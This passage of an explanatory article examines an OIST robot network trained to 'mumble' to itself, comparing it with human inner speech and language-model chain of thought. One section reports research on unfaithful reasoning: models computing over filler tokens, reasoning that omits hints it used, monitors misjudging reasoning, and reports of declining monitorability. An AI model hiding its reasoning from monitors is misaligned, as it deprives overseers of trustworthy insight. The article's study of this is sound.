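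Nedergaard and Lupyan did not preregister the study, and they accept that some other trait, such as conscientiousness, might explain the differences. They propose the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech, although many of their low scorers reported having some. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, argues that the study provides no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between people with more and less inner speech.

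There is also some evidence that the questionnaire picks up a real difference between people. A study by Kepinska and colleagues, summarised in Gauker's *Symposium on Inner Speech* (2026), gave people the same questionnaire and scanned their brains at rest. Those who reported more inner speech had more shared activity between the brain's language network and regions involved in planning and abstract reasoning. A correlation at rest can't show whether inner speech causes the shared activity or helps anyone do a task.

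### Inner speech in the motor cortex

Recordings from inside the brain can show when people talk to themselves without being told to. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from four people with severe speech impairments from motor neurone disease (ALS) or a stroke. All four had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, for research on devices that turn brain activity into speech. Trying to say a word and only imagining it produced similar patterns of activity, but the patterns were weaker for imagined words.

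One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and after a delay moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody mentioned inner speech to the participant. A computer program could use activity in a brain area involved in speech to identify the arrow at each position better than chance. It could not do this when there was only one arrow to remember, or when the participant copied a drawing made of three lines. The signal therefore didn't come simply from preparing to move the hand.

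Kunz and colleagues then asked this participant to remember the arrows either in words or as a picture. The signal was stronger with words, but recall was perfect either way, so the participant could remember three arrows without inner speech. A second participant showed a weaker effect, which appeared only once the movement began.

Two participants looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted those of one kind. A program trained on instructed inner speech decoded number words from their brain activity. It decoded each word separately, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The decoded numbers still rose during the trials, by an average of 0.48 per word in one participant and 0.33 in the other. A perfectly decoded count would rise by one per word, so the decoding was rough, but the same analysis of ordinary imagined sentences showed no rise.

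These people appear to have counted with number words, whereas the OIST network may only repeat a single sound. The recordings show that inner speech accompanies counting and holding a sequence in memory, but not whether the participants would have counted less accurately without it. The evidence that inner speech helps comes mainly from experiments that suppress it and from comparisons between groups.

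### Linguistic active inference

Yao's linguistic active inference theory describes human inner speech in the same framework that the OIST researchers used for their network. In this theory, inner speech turns a complicated experience into a word, which helps a person decide what they are perceiving. It also turns an abstract goal into particular actions. The OIST network does something similar when its goal is a word and it has to find the matching movements.

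A word helps perception by making an expectation more precise. Suppose a person combines an expectation with what they see, and both are bell curves. The best estimate is

estimate = k × expectation + (1 − k) × evidence, where k = σe² / (σe² + σp²).

Here σp is the standard deviation of the expectation and σe is that of the evidence. With a blurred picture, both might be 2, so the expectation gets half the weight. If silently saying "kettle" lowers σp to 1, the expectation's weight rises to 80%. With a sharp picture and σe at 0.5, the same word raises the weight only from about 6% to 20%. Words should therefore matter most, and wrong words should do the most damage, when the evidence is poor.

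Yao's abstract for the symposium describes a test of this idea. People watch videos of everyday objects that come into focus over ten seconds, and press a key when they recognise one. In one condition they keep saying "aluminium", and in the other they tap a foot. Yao predicts that people free to talk to themselves will guess early, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, so their decision times will vary widely. Repeating "aluminium" should make them slower but more consistent. The difference should be large only in people who habitually think in words.

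These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, which matters because critics say the framework can fit any behaviour. A pilot with 24 people gave results consistent with them, and Yao planned a larger, preregistered study. Nedergaard and Lupyan's fourth test may be a problem for the theory. People took longer to tell apart silhouettes of two cats than those of a cat and a dog, which suggests that the category affected what they saw, but the size of this effect was unrelated to their inner speech. However, the silhouettes were clear, and according to the theory, words matter mainly when things are unclear.

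Fernyhough and Borghi (2023), in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, raise a broader problem with accounts based on prediction. Many of these describe inner speech as ordinary speech without the movements, and so leave out how language changes as a child internalizes it.

### The network and the child

The network's results are closest to people's in holding sequences and learning new tasks. Self-directed language helps with both, at least under some conditions. The results match less well for task switching. OIST reports some of its largest gains in multitasking, even though the network is given a goal word. When people have a cue telling them which task to do, suppressing their inner speech does little harm to their switching. But the network may have to remember its goal for many steps, while a person can look at a plus sign beside each problem.

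Their self-talk also has different origins. According to *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* (2025), private speech becomes more common from about age three and becomes internal around seven, with whispering and mouthed words in between. *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* (2026) cites earlier work in which children aged three to six could already count silently to a measurable degree.

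By then, children have had years of conversation in which other people's words guided their behaviour. The OIST network learns its self-talk from targets that specify how many times to mumble. Those targets are somewhat like a parent counting stairs aloud until the child joins in, except that the parent is talking to the child, who can answer, ask for help or start counting something else. The network has no conversation to internalise, so its success doesn't show whether children need one.

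Children and adults also adjust their self-talk to the situation. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe evidence that private speech varies with the difficulty of a task, and a theory in which adults' inner speech expands from a few condensed words into fuller sentences under stress. Yao expects inner speech to change as prediction errors rise and fall. A network with a fixed number of mumbles per task can't model this unless it learns when to mumble. Queißer says that mirroring human development better will require noisier, more changeable surroundings, which might lead a network to learn this timing.

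Researchers could still use the model to design experiments on people. If its mumbles work as labels during training, people who learn to reverse sequences under suppression should do worse on unfamiliar items later, even once they are free to talk to themselves. If the words instead guide each action as it happens, people should recover soon after suppression ends. In Van 't Wout and Jarrold's first experiment, errors in the second half were slightly higher after suppression than after tapping, which is a faint hint of a lasting effect. But the difference just missed significance, and the pictures were not new.

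Researchers could also ask people to say one syllable for each item in a sequence, or the same number of syllables at unrelated moments. If syllables help by marking the steps, only those matched to the items should help. The benefit should grow when people have to alternate between reversing and repeating, as OIST reports it did for the network. If people with little inner speech could reverse long, unfamiliar sequences as well as everyone else without talking aloud, the network would be a poor guide to how people do the task.

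## Is this the same as the written reasoning of language models?

The AI in the OIST study and many chatbots both produce language for their own use, but the language has a different function in each. These chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Readers could easily think that OIST's headline, that AI learns better when it talks to itself, refers to chains of thought.

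### How chain of thought works

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process the whole text so far in one pass through a fixed number of layers and then output the next token:

next token = f(token 1, token 2, …, token n).

The program adds each new token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once the model has written "the second item is swing", those words are part of its input, so the text serves as memory. The model retrieves information from it through attention, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions.

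Writing also gives the model more steps of computation. Suppose someone lists 200 swaps among five coloured cups and asks for their final order. Each swap applies to the result of the one before, and a transformer that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to work through them. If it writes down the order after every swap, each pass has to deal with only one swap. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve problems of this kind in general if they answer immediately, but can with a long enough chain of thought.

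Extra computation is one of the main benefits of chain of thought, but it can't explain the OIST result, because the OIST network's mumbles add no time steps. A recurrent network updates its state at every time step, whether it is mumbling or silent, so it doesn't need to write to keep computing.

The technique dates from 2021, when Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that a large model would write out its steps if its prompt contained a few worked examples. Developers later added worked solutions to the training data, and they now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In the method behind DeepSeek-R1, described in *Nature* in 2025, the model writes many attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the text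 that led to correct answers more likely. The reward depends mainly on the final answer, so the model has a lot of freedom in what it writes before that.

### Reversing the same list

The invented task of reversing "raise, swing, dip" shows how the two systems differ. In the OIST columns, the network is assumed to repeat one sound, once per movement.

| Step | OIST network's movement | OIST network's language | Language model's text |
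|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | "reverse" | "There are three movements." |
| 2 | dip | "mm" | "The third is dip." |
| 3 | swing | "mm" | "The second is swing." |
| 4 | raise | "mm" | "The first is raise." |
| 5 | none | silence | "Answer: dip, swing, raise." |

A current language model could reverse three items without writing anything first, but writing out the steps would help with a list of several hundred. The language model finishes its reasoning before it answers, whereas the OIST network mumbles while it carries out the movements.

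If the list were "nod, twist, point" instead, the mumbles would stay the same, but most of the language model's text would change. If someone deleted the original list after step 4, the language model could still get the answer from its own text, whereas the mumbles would show only that there had been three movements. The language model keeps the content in its text, while the OIST network keeps it in memory slots.

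| | OIST network | Language model with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Mumbles that mark or count steps | Sentences, equations or code about the problem |
| How it learns to do so | Targets that set the number of mumbles | Worked examples and reinforcement learning |
| Does the output return as input? | Neither OIST nor Cohen reports this | Yes, at every token |
| Separate memory | Several slots | No built-in slots, only the text and the model's internal record of it |
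| Size | A small network trained on sparse data | Up to a trillion weights or more, trained on vast amounts of text |

If the new network works like the earlier PV-RNN in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (2022), its mumbles don't return as input and can't affect later movements. A language model's chain of thought does return as input, so it can affect every later token.

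Some systems fall between the two. The agents in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* generate new language at fixed intervals and use it to choose their actions until the next update. Their words return as input, but an agent may act on the same words many times.

OIST's network is much smaller than a large language model. The language model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. OIST gives no figure for its network, which Queißer calls a "lightweight alternative". A method that helps a small network keep count may add little to a model that can already write numbers and read them back.

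### Why worked steps help a model learn

A chain of thought can also help as training data, much as the self-mumbling targets may help by acting as extra labels. *CoT Information* (2025) illustrates this with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. A learner can work out the table from fewer examples if it sees a record of which rule the machine used at each step and what it did, because the final output shows only the combined effect of the rules.

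*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates how much of this kind of training is enough in a simplified model. Each problem is to find the D numbers that best fit some data. The worked solution starts by guessing zero for all of them and improves the guess in K small steps, a procedure called gradient descent. A simplified transformer learns to predict each guess from the data and the previous guess. In the test, it repeats this prediction on a new problem for more steps than any training solution contained.

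Success depends on what Takanami and Pehlevan call the training budget,

φ = M × (K − 1) / D,

where M is the number of training problems. The formula leaves out one step per problem because the first step always starts from zero, and so can't show how to use the current guess. The model has D² adjustable numbers, and each remaining step provides D equations that constrain them. If every problem has more data points than unknowns, the model learns the exact procedure when φ is greater than 1.

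With 100 unknowns, for example, 60 problems of two steps each give φ = 0.6, which isn't enough. Adding a third step to each problem raises φ to 1.2. The model can then continue correctly past the third step, although it has never seen a longer solution. Problems with less data need a larger budget, because several different procedures can fit the same examples. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without repeated numbers, where a learner can't tell whether the procedure should also remove duplicates.

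Below the threshold, more reasoning steps can make the answer worse. In some cases errors add up, so an error of 0.1 at every step becomes 2 after 20 steps. In others, each step also amplifies the existing error, and if it multiplies that error by 1.2 before adding another 0.1, the total after 20 steps is about 18.7.

More training can also worsen performance before improving it. When each problem has little data, a model trained on a moderate number of worked steps can do worse over a long test than one trained on very few, because it has learned to build on its previous guess but not yet to do so correctly. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same pattern when they trained less simplified attention models with 32 unknowns.

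This theory makes it more plausible that the OIST network could learn from self-mumbling targets to count beyond the longest sequence in its training. If the theory applies here, the content of the targets also matters, because steps that nearly repeat one another add little information about the procedure. The network should then learn counting better from "one, two, three" than from "mm, mm, mm". The comparison is loose, though, because the theory concerns a model that fits numbers to data and receives its own output at every step.

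### Dots in place of words

If a chain of thought helped only through its meaning, replacing the words with dots should remove the benefit. Pfau and colleagues tested this with a small transformer of 34 million weights. One task was to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

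The transformer failed on longer lists when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer. On a second constructed task, it reached 94% with dots.

A dot carries no information about the problem, but the network computes hidden values at its position, and later positions can use them. One dot's position can hold the sum of 10 and 73 while another holds the sum of 10 and 27. The network can then check all the pairs against the remaining items. This works only when the parts of a problem can be solved at the same time, so dots would not help in the same way with a long series of cup swaps.

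Pfau and colleagues also found that the transformer learned to use dots only if its training included worked solutions that split the problem into such parallel parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions weren't enough. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

Newer models do benefit from filler tokens. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on mathematics problems from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without written reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found a much larger gain in *Reading Between the Dots*, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

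Brauer and colleagues also examined what the model computed at the filler positions. When it had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was readable from its hidden activity at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. The researchers also copied the hidden activity at the filler positions from one problem to another. This sometimes made the model give the answer to the problem the activity came from, so the activity affected the result.

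When the model reasoned in writing, each intermediate value appeared inside the model immediately before it wrote the value down. By contrast, the computation over dots resembled an ordinary single pass spread across more positions.

Filler can improve a model's answers without any hidden work on the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, though filler never matched ordinary written reasoning. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the filler positions could not access the question, so the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

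In a test that comes close to mumbling, Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, to produce its own filler and not reason in words. It complied in 71% of attempts. In those, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25, although the counting had nothing to do with the equations. The OIST network can't benefit from extra positions in this way, but the result adds to the case for testing it with shuffled mumbles.

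### Does the text describe the computation?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The experiments with dots show that a model can do important computation that does not appear in its text. The text can also be misleading. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which researchers put hints into questions, and the rate at which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20%.

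*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a human or automated monitor can use the text to detect a problem. In one experiment, a language model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern of hidden activity associated with identifying a flaw and suppressed it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The result is modest evidence that the model's stated reasoning had some connection to its computation.

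Yet a jury of three other language models gave the analyses the right rating only 42% of the time, even though it had the correct answers. Always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. A monitor can therefore fail even when the text has some connection to the computation.

Developers have recently reported that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The model can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman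 still consider chain of thought one of the most valuable tools for overseeing AI, because readable reasoning can reveal harmful plans even if incomplete.

Like a language model's written reasoning, the network's trained mumbling may not reflect how it chooses its actions. Training sets the number of mumbles, so three mumbles during three movements show that the training worked. They don't show that the network used a count to choose its movements, because one process could produce the mumbles while another controls the arm.

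Mistakes would help show whether the network's mumbles and movements depend on the same count. If they do, a network that makes four movements instead of three should also mumble four times. Researchers could also alter the hidden activity that seems to hold the count and see whether the mumbles and movements change together. Neither OIST nor Cohen describes such a test.

### Is either of them inner speech?

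The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks language models could play the role of inner speech, but only as part of a larger system. Buckner's draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* argues that a model trained only to predict text lacks much of what guides a person's words, including lasting memories, stable goals and a body. Such a model also reflects the language of millions of people instead of one person's point of view. Buckner therefore compares it to the human language faculty, which is only one part of the mind.

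On this view, such a model is good at describing problems in useful words and keeping track of relations across long sequences. These abilities could help other components that handle vision, memory or movement. Buckner takes Vygotsky's side against Piaget, who thought that children's self-directed speech was a dead end. A child learning to tie shoes, for example, has to remember the order of the movements and keep attending to the right part of the lace. A rhyme about rabbit ears helps with both. Buckner acknowledges that his description of what language models lack applies best to older models such as GPT-3, but the proposal to combine language with other components doesn't depend on that description.

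The OIST network has roughly the structure that Buckner recommends, with a linguistic layer connected to layers for movement and to a separate memory. But its language has little of the vocabulary or grammar that Buckner values in language models. It can mark the steps of tying a shoe, but it doesn't have the words to describe the loops as a rabbit's ears.

*MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025) describes a system based on the same analogy and built with ordinary language models. Between turns of a conversation, the system writes notes about the user's goals, its own reasoning and facts to remember. A controller then condenses these notes into a first-person summary, which replaces the previous one and guides the next reply. For example, if a user mentions a trauma involving avalanches and later asks about a skiing trip, the summary should still mention the trauma.

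Hsing tested seven language models on 337 conversations of this kind. They responded appropriately 69% of the time on their own and 84% of the time with MIRROR. Using only the controller raised the average to about 81%, so most of the gain came without the separate notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 87% with the controller alone and 82% with the full system. These comparisons support keeping a short, regularly rewritten summary. They don't show that writing it in the first person helps, because they remove whole components without changing that wording.

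*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (Liu and Wang, 2026) argues more broadly that people use inner speech to put the steps of a problem in order, and that models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate this process by writing out their reasoning. The resemblance is real, but the argument rests mainly on analogy.

There is a good case that the likeness is superficial. Inner speech develops out of conversation, while reinforcement learning keeps whatever text leads to right answers. That text doesn't have to be language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in abstract tokens, which carry information but have no meaning for a human reader. Human inner speech may also shrink to a few fragments, but the speaker can usually expand them into sentences.

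If inner speech means any language that a system produces for its own use, both the mumbles and a chain of thought qualify. But a chain of thought is closer to working on paper, because the model stores its intermediate results in the text and reads them back. The OIST network's mumbling is more like counting under one's breath while doing something else.

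## Do the claims about little data and real robots hold up?

The OIST network is far smaller than the language models behind chatbots. According to OIST's release, Queißer finds the combination of working memory and inner speech exciting because it "can work with sparse data", whereas training such models to generalise usually takes extensive data sets. He calls the system a "complementary, lightweight alternative" and hopes to apply what the researchers learn to household or farm robots. The release includes no measurements to support these claims.

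### What "sparse data" could mean

"Sparse" can describe the number of training examples or the share of possible situations they cover. The laboratory used the second sense in an earlier robot study, *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024), where a sparser training set left out more of the possible pairings of an action with an object. A network that practises 16 of 40 pairings has sparse data in this sense even if it practises each one a thousand times.

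In either sense, testing the claim takes a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training data. Researchers would draw one curve for networks with self-talk and another for networks without it. Here are two such curves with invented numbers:

| Training sequences | Correct without self-talk | Correct with self-talk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 55% |
| 100 | 55% | 70% |
| 200 | 70% | 80% |
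| 400 | 80% | 85% |

The silent network needs 200 sequences to get 70% right and the mumbling one needs 100, so self-talk halves the data needed. The row for 200 sequences alone would show that self-talk adds ten percentage points, but not how much data it saves. Neither OIST nor Cohen reports results for more than one size of training set.

The saving in sequences could also be larger than the saving in total training information, because self-mumbling targets add information to every sequence. In Takanami and Pehlevan's theory of worked solutions, for example, lengthening each solution from two steps to three halves the number of problems needed, but the total number of informative steps stays the same.

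The extra labels take almost no work to produce in a simulation, since the program that generates a sequence can also count its movements. Labeling recordings from a real kitchen would require somebody to watch them and mark where each movement begins and ends.

### Small networks can still need a lot of computing

The "lightweight" claim is best judged against a different type of model, such as a small transformer, trained on the same sequences and tested on the same tasks, but neither OIST nor Cohen reports such a baseline. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the network is small because self-talk and memory slots are efficient or because the tasks are easy enough for any small network.

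Researchers should also compare computing time, because even a small network can be slow. Active inference revises a plan many times before the robot moves. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' program took several minutes to produce one plan, mainly because every revision sent errors back through the layers that process images. The new network apparently has no such layers, so it should be quicker, but a household robot would need them.

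Learning from a few examples can also take a long time. Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, taught a robot from ten demonstrations. After each new demonstration, their program ran 30,000 rounds of training on batches of eight sequences, a total of 240,000 passes through a sequence. Seven of the sequences in each batch were generated by the network itself and included to preserve its earlier learning.

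### Percentages in the news coverage

Two websites give figures for the benefits of self-talk. Mammoth Times' *Beyond the Silence* is a syndicated article by TokenRing AI, a company that offers tools for running AI agents. It credits the OIST models with a 92% self-correction rate, a 45% reduction in training data and far fewer of the "hallucinations" that language models produce. A table in WorkInVirtual's *Scientists Unlock AI's "Inner Voice" to Revolutionize Learning* gives a data reduction of up to 40%, and success rates on complex sequences of about 62% for traditional models and 88% for models with inner speech or working memory.

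None of these numbers appear in OIST's release or in the journal article captions that Cohen reproduces. Neither website cites a table or figure in the article where a reader could check them.

WorkInVirtual attributes its numbers to "the broader field of cognitive AI research", not to the OIST study. A note under the table says they reflect a trajectory in cognitive robotics, but no benchmark or study is named. Because the table appears under a headline about OIST, readers could easily mistake it for the study's results.

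TokenRing does attribute its figures to the OIST team. The 92% self-correction rate is hard to interpret because calculating it requires counting the network's mistakes and how many it later corrected, and neither OIST nor Cohen describes the network correcting mistakes. The claim about hallucinations makes no sense because a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and the OIST network produces movements and mumbling. Unless the percentages appear in the journal article, there is no good basis for citing them as results of the study.

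The TokenRing article also describes mumbling as a rehearsal in which the AI reconsiders its logic before acting, whereas OIST says the network learns to talk to itself a set number of times. The article predicts consumer robots with this ability by late 2026, but Queißer gives no date for any robot.

Some coverage also contains smaller exaggerations that are easier to miss. Cohen writes that the models "learn faster", but OIST reports only better performance and gives no training times. Cohen also suggests that such systems could cut the energy needed to train large models, but the study did not use a large model. *When AI talks to itself* (Sandle, 2026) lists efficiency first among the gains it says researchers have demonstrated from internal dialogue. Showing an efficiency gain in the OIST study would require learning curves and timings, which neither OIST nor Cohen provides.

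### Words and actions on a robot arm

Better evidence about robots comes from related networks. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues published a study in *Science Robotics* in 2025, according to OIST's list of the unit's publications. They recorded a real robot arm handling blocks of five colours. The arm could grasp a block, move it in one of four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow block, which makes eight actions and 40 action-colour pairings.

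The network used a PV-RNN to link language to images and joint angles, and it planned by active inference from a goal sentence such as "put green on blue".

The researchers also made smaller sets of 30, 15 and 9 pairings. They trained networks on roughly 80%, 60% or 40% of each set and tested them on the rest. When a pairing was familiar and only the blocks' positions were new, set size hardly mattered. On new pairings, networks did better when trained on a larger set. Training on 60% of the pairings was enough for good generalisation in the two largest sets, but training on 40% gave poor results in every set.

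The network generalised well with 24 of the 40 pairings but not with 16, which is a fairly sharp limit. This comparison is the closest thing to a learning curve for the laboratory's "sparse data". When the network failed, it usually planned a sensible movement with the wrong block, or a different action from the one in the sentence.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect the limit to matter less with a bigger vocabulary. They think the experience a robot needs will grow with the number of words, not the number of ways to combine them. For example, 100 verbs, 100 nouns and 100 adverbs make a million combinations but are only 300 words. If they are right, robots could learn rich instructions from little data. This is still unproven, because their largest set had only eight actions and five colours.

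Working memory clearly helped. On new pairings, the average error in predicted images was 0.0249 for the full network, which had two visual memories and an attention module. Networks trained with only one of the memories had errors of 0.0543 and 0.0506, roughly twice as large. Without memories or attention, the error was 0.0960. Joint-angle errors followed the same pattern but differed less, at 0.0117 for the full network and about 0.016 for those with one memory.

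Language here served a different purpose from self-mumbling. The network predicted the same goal sentence at every step, so the sentence could keep the goal available but couldn't indicate how much of the task was done.

The researchers also never had the arm carry out the plans they tested. Coarse camera images would have limited the arm's precision, as they did in the 2021 block-stacking study. The researchers estimate that 256-by-256-pixel images would reduce position errors to less than one centimetre, but planning would then take even longer.

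### A caregiving robot

In *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots*, Idei, Miyake and colleagues (2025) trained a PV-RNN on two jobs for a humanoid robot, lifting a mannequin from lying to sitting and wiping its body with a towel. At each step the network predicted 28 joint angles and torques and 32,256 values from two cameras, without first reducing the large images to a few features.

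An operator recorded the 18 training sequences, nine for each job, by controlling the robot remotely. That is very little data for such a large input. But the six test sequences came from the same two jobs and the same three bed heights as the training data, so the network only had to handle new recordings of the same kinds of situation.

The network could predict sharp images of 64 by 64 pixels even when it received only blurred images of 16 by 16 pixels and the signals from the joints. Its errors grew as the images became coarser, but they grew much less when it also had the joint signals.

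Idei and colleagues also checked whether learning one job harmed the other. Adding up to nine wiping sequences had no significant effect on lifting. Adding lifting sequences made wiping slightly but significantly worse. A single multitasking score might not show such a difference, so the same check would be useful for the OIST network's reversing and regenerating tasks.

All the tests ran in simulation. The network predicted sequences that had already been recorded, so a bad prediction never led to a bad movement. On a real robot, a hand that reaches slightly too low changes what the cameras see next, so errors can build up. The mannequin also weighed only 8 kg.

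### A robot with a human tutor

Fukushima and Tani did let their robot act. It had to pick up a red cylinder with both hands from anywhere in a circle 36 cm across, put it down in the centre and return to its starting posture. The robot had ten lessons of 65 seconds each, less than 11 minutes in total, and its PV-RNN trained after every lesson.

The researchers compared two ways of teaching. In one-way tutoring, the robot's arms were limp and a person moved them through the task. In two-way tutoring, the robot tried the task itself and the person pushed its arms only when it went wrong. The first lesson was one-way in both cases, because the robot could not yet do any of the task.

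The researchers repeated the whole procedure with three sets of object positions and tested the robot alone on ten new positions each time. In the later stages, with an error limit of about 65 mm, the robot succeeded in 90.0% of tests after two-way tutoring and in 10.0% after one-way tutoring. With a stricter limit of about 44 mm, the rates were 76.7% and 10.0%.

Both robots had the same number of lessons, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. One-way demonstrations varied in shape and timing, even when they succeeded. Two-way demonstrations stayed closer to what the robot had already learned and were easier for the network to predict. The tutor also had to push less as the lessons went on.

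This supports Queißer's general point that learning depends on the interactions built into training. But it is not evidence that self-talk helps, because the robot interacted with a person and used no language.

The tutor was one of the experimenters and may have unintentionally taught differently in the two conditions. Fukushima and Tani therefore repeated the comparison with an AI tutor, and two-way tutoring again led to more consistent movements and better generalisation. They trained the AI tutor on 555 computer-generated movements, so this version required a lot of data for the tutor, though still little for the learner.

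### What inner speech would face on a robot

These experiments have gone some way towards dealing with several of the difficulties of real robots:

| Difficulty | Progress with related networks | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed camera images | Idei and colleagues' network predicted over 32,000 visual values | A robot acting on the predictions |
| Poor sensing | The same network used joint signals to make up for blurred images | Tests with sudden changes in the surroundings |
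| Physical contact | Fukushima and Tani's robot learned while a person pushed its arms | Full images and more than one human tutor |
| New instructions | Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' network planned for unfamiliar pairings | Carrying out the plans on a real arm |

No experiment combined all of these. Fukushima and Tani's robot received the object's position as two coordinates instead of an image, so it had 16 numbers to predict at each step. Idei and colleagues' network had to predict about 2,000 times as many numbers, but it never moved a robot in the tests. None of the three networks had self-mumbling targets.

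Adding self-talk to a robot would create new problems. If someone bumps the robot's arm halfway through its second wave, the robot may have to start the wave again. A network that has learned to mumble whenever the arm starts to rise would probably then mumble a third time, even though the robot is still on its second wave. In a simulation without interruptions, this network would look as good as one that correctly mumbles once per wave.

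Many household jobs also have no fixed number of steps. A robot should wipe a table until it is clean, so a target that sets the number of mumbles in advance doesn't suit the task.

The top part of Idei and colleagues' network changed its state most at the boundaries between stages, such as the moment when the robot began to lift, although nobody had labelled them. If a network can find such boundaries by itself, self-talk that marks them may add little. But the change from reaching for the towel to wiping was less distinct, so a label could be more useful there.

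Queißer wants to make the simulations "messier", with noisy and changing surroundings, before trying inner speech on a robot. The unit already has some experience with such conditions. OIST's *cnru annual report fy2024* (2025) lists a study of a robot learning in a dynamic environment, a simulation of exploration under noisy observation, and work on physical contact between people and robots. A good first test would be to repeat the comparison with and without self-mumbling while disturbing the movements, to see which network makes counting errors sooner.

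### Follow-up and replication

The unit has apparently published no follow-up to the inner-speech article. OIST's annual report for the year to March 2026 lists the unit's articles, talks and posters, and only the original article has inner speech in its title. Fukushima and Tani's later tutoring study addresses a different question.

Work by other groups doesn't replicate the result either. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* came out in February 2026, soon after OIST's announcement, but it is about steering agents that imitate behaviour. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) predates the OIST study and examines how hearing a robot's self-talk affects people's trust in it, not whether self-talk helps the robot learn.

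An outside group may have repeated the OIST experiment without attracting attention, since the unit's annual report covers only its own work. If nobody has, a lack of compute is unlikely to be the reason, because a network this small should be easy to retrain many times. Retraining it with and without mumbling, on training sets of different sizes, would also provide the missing learning curves.
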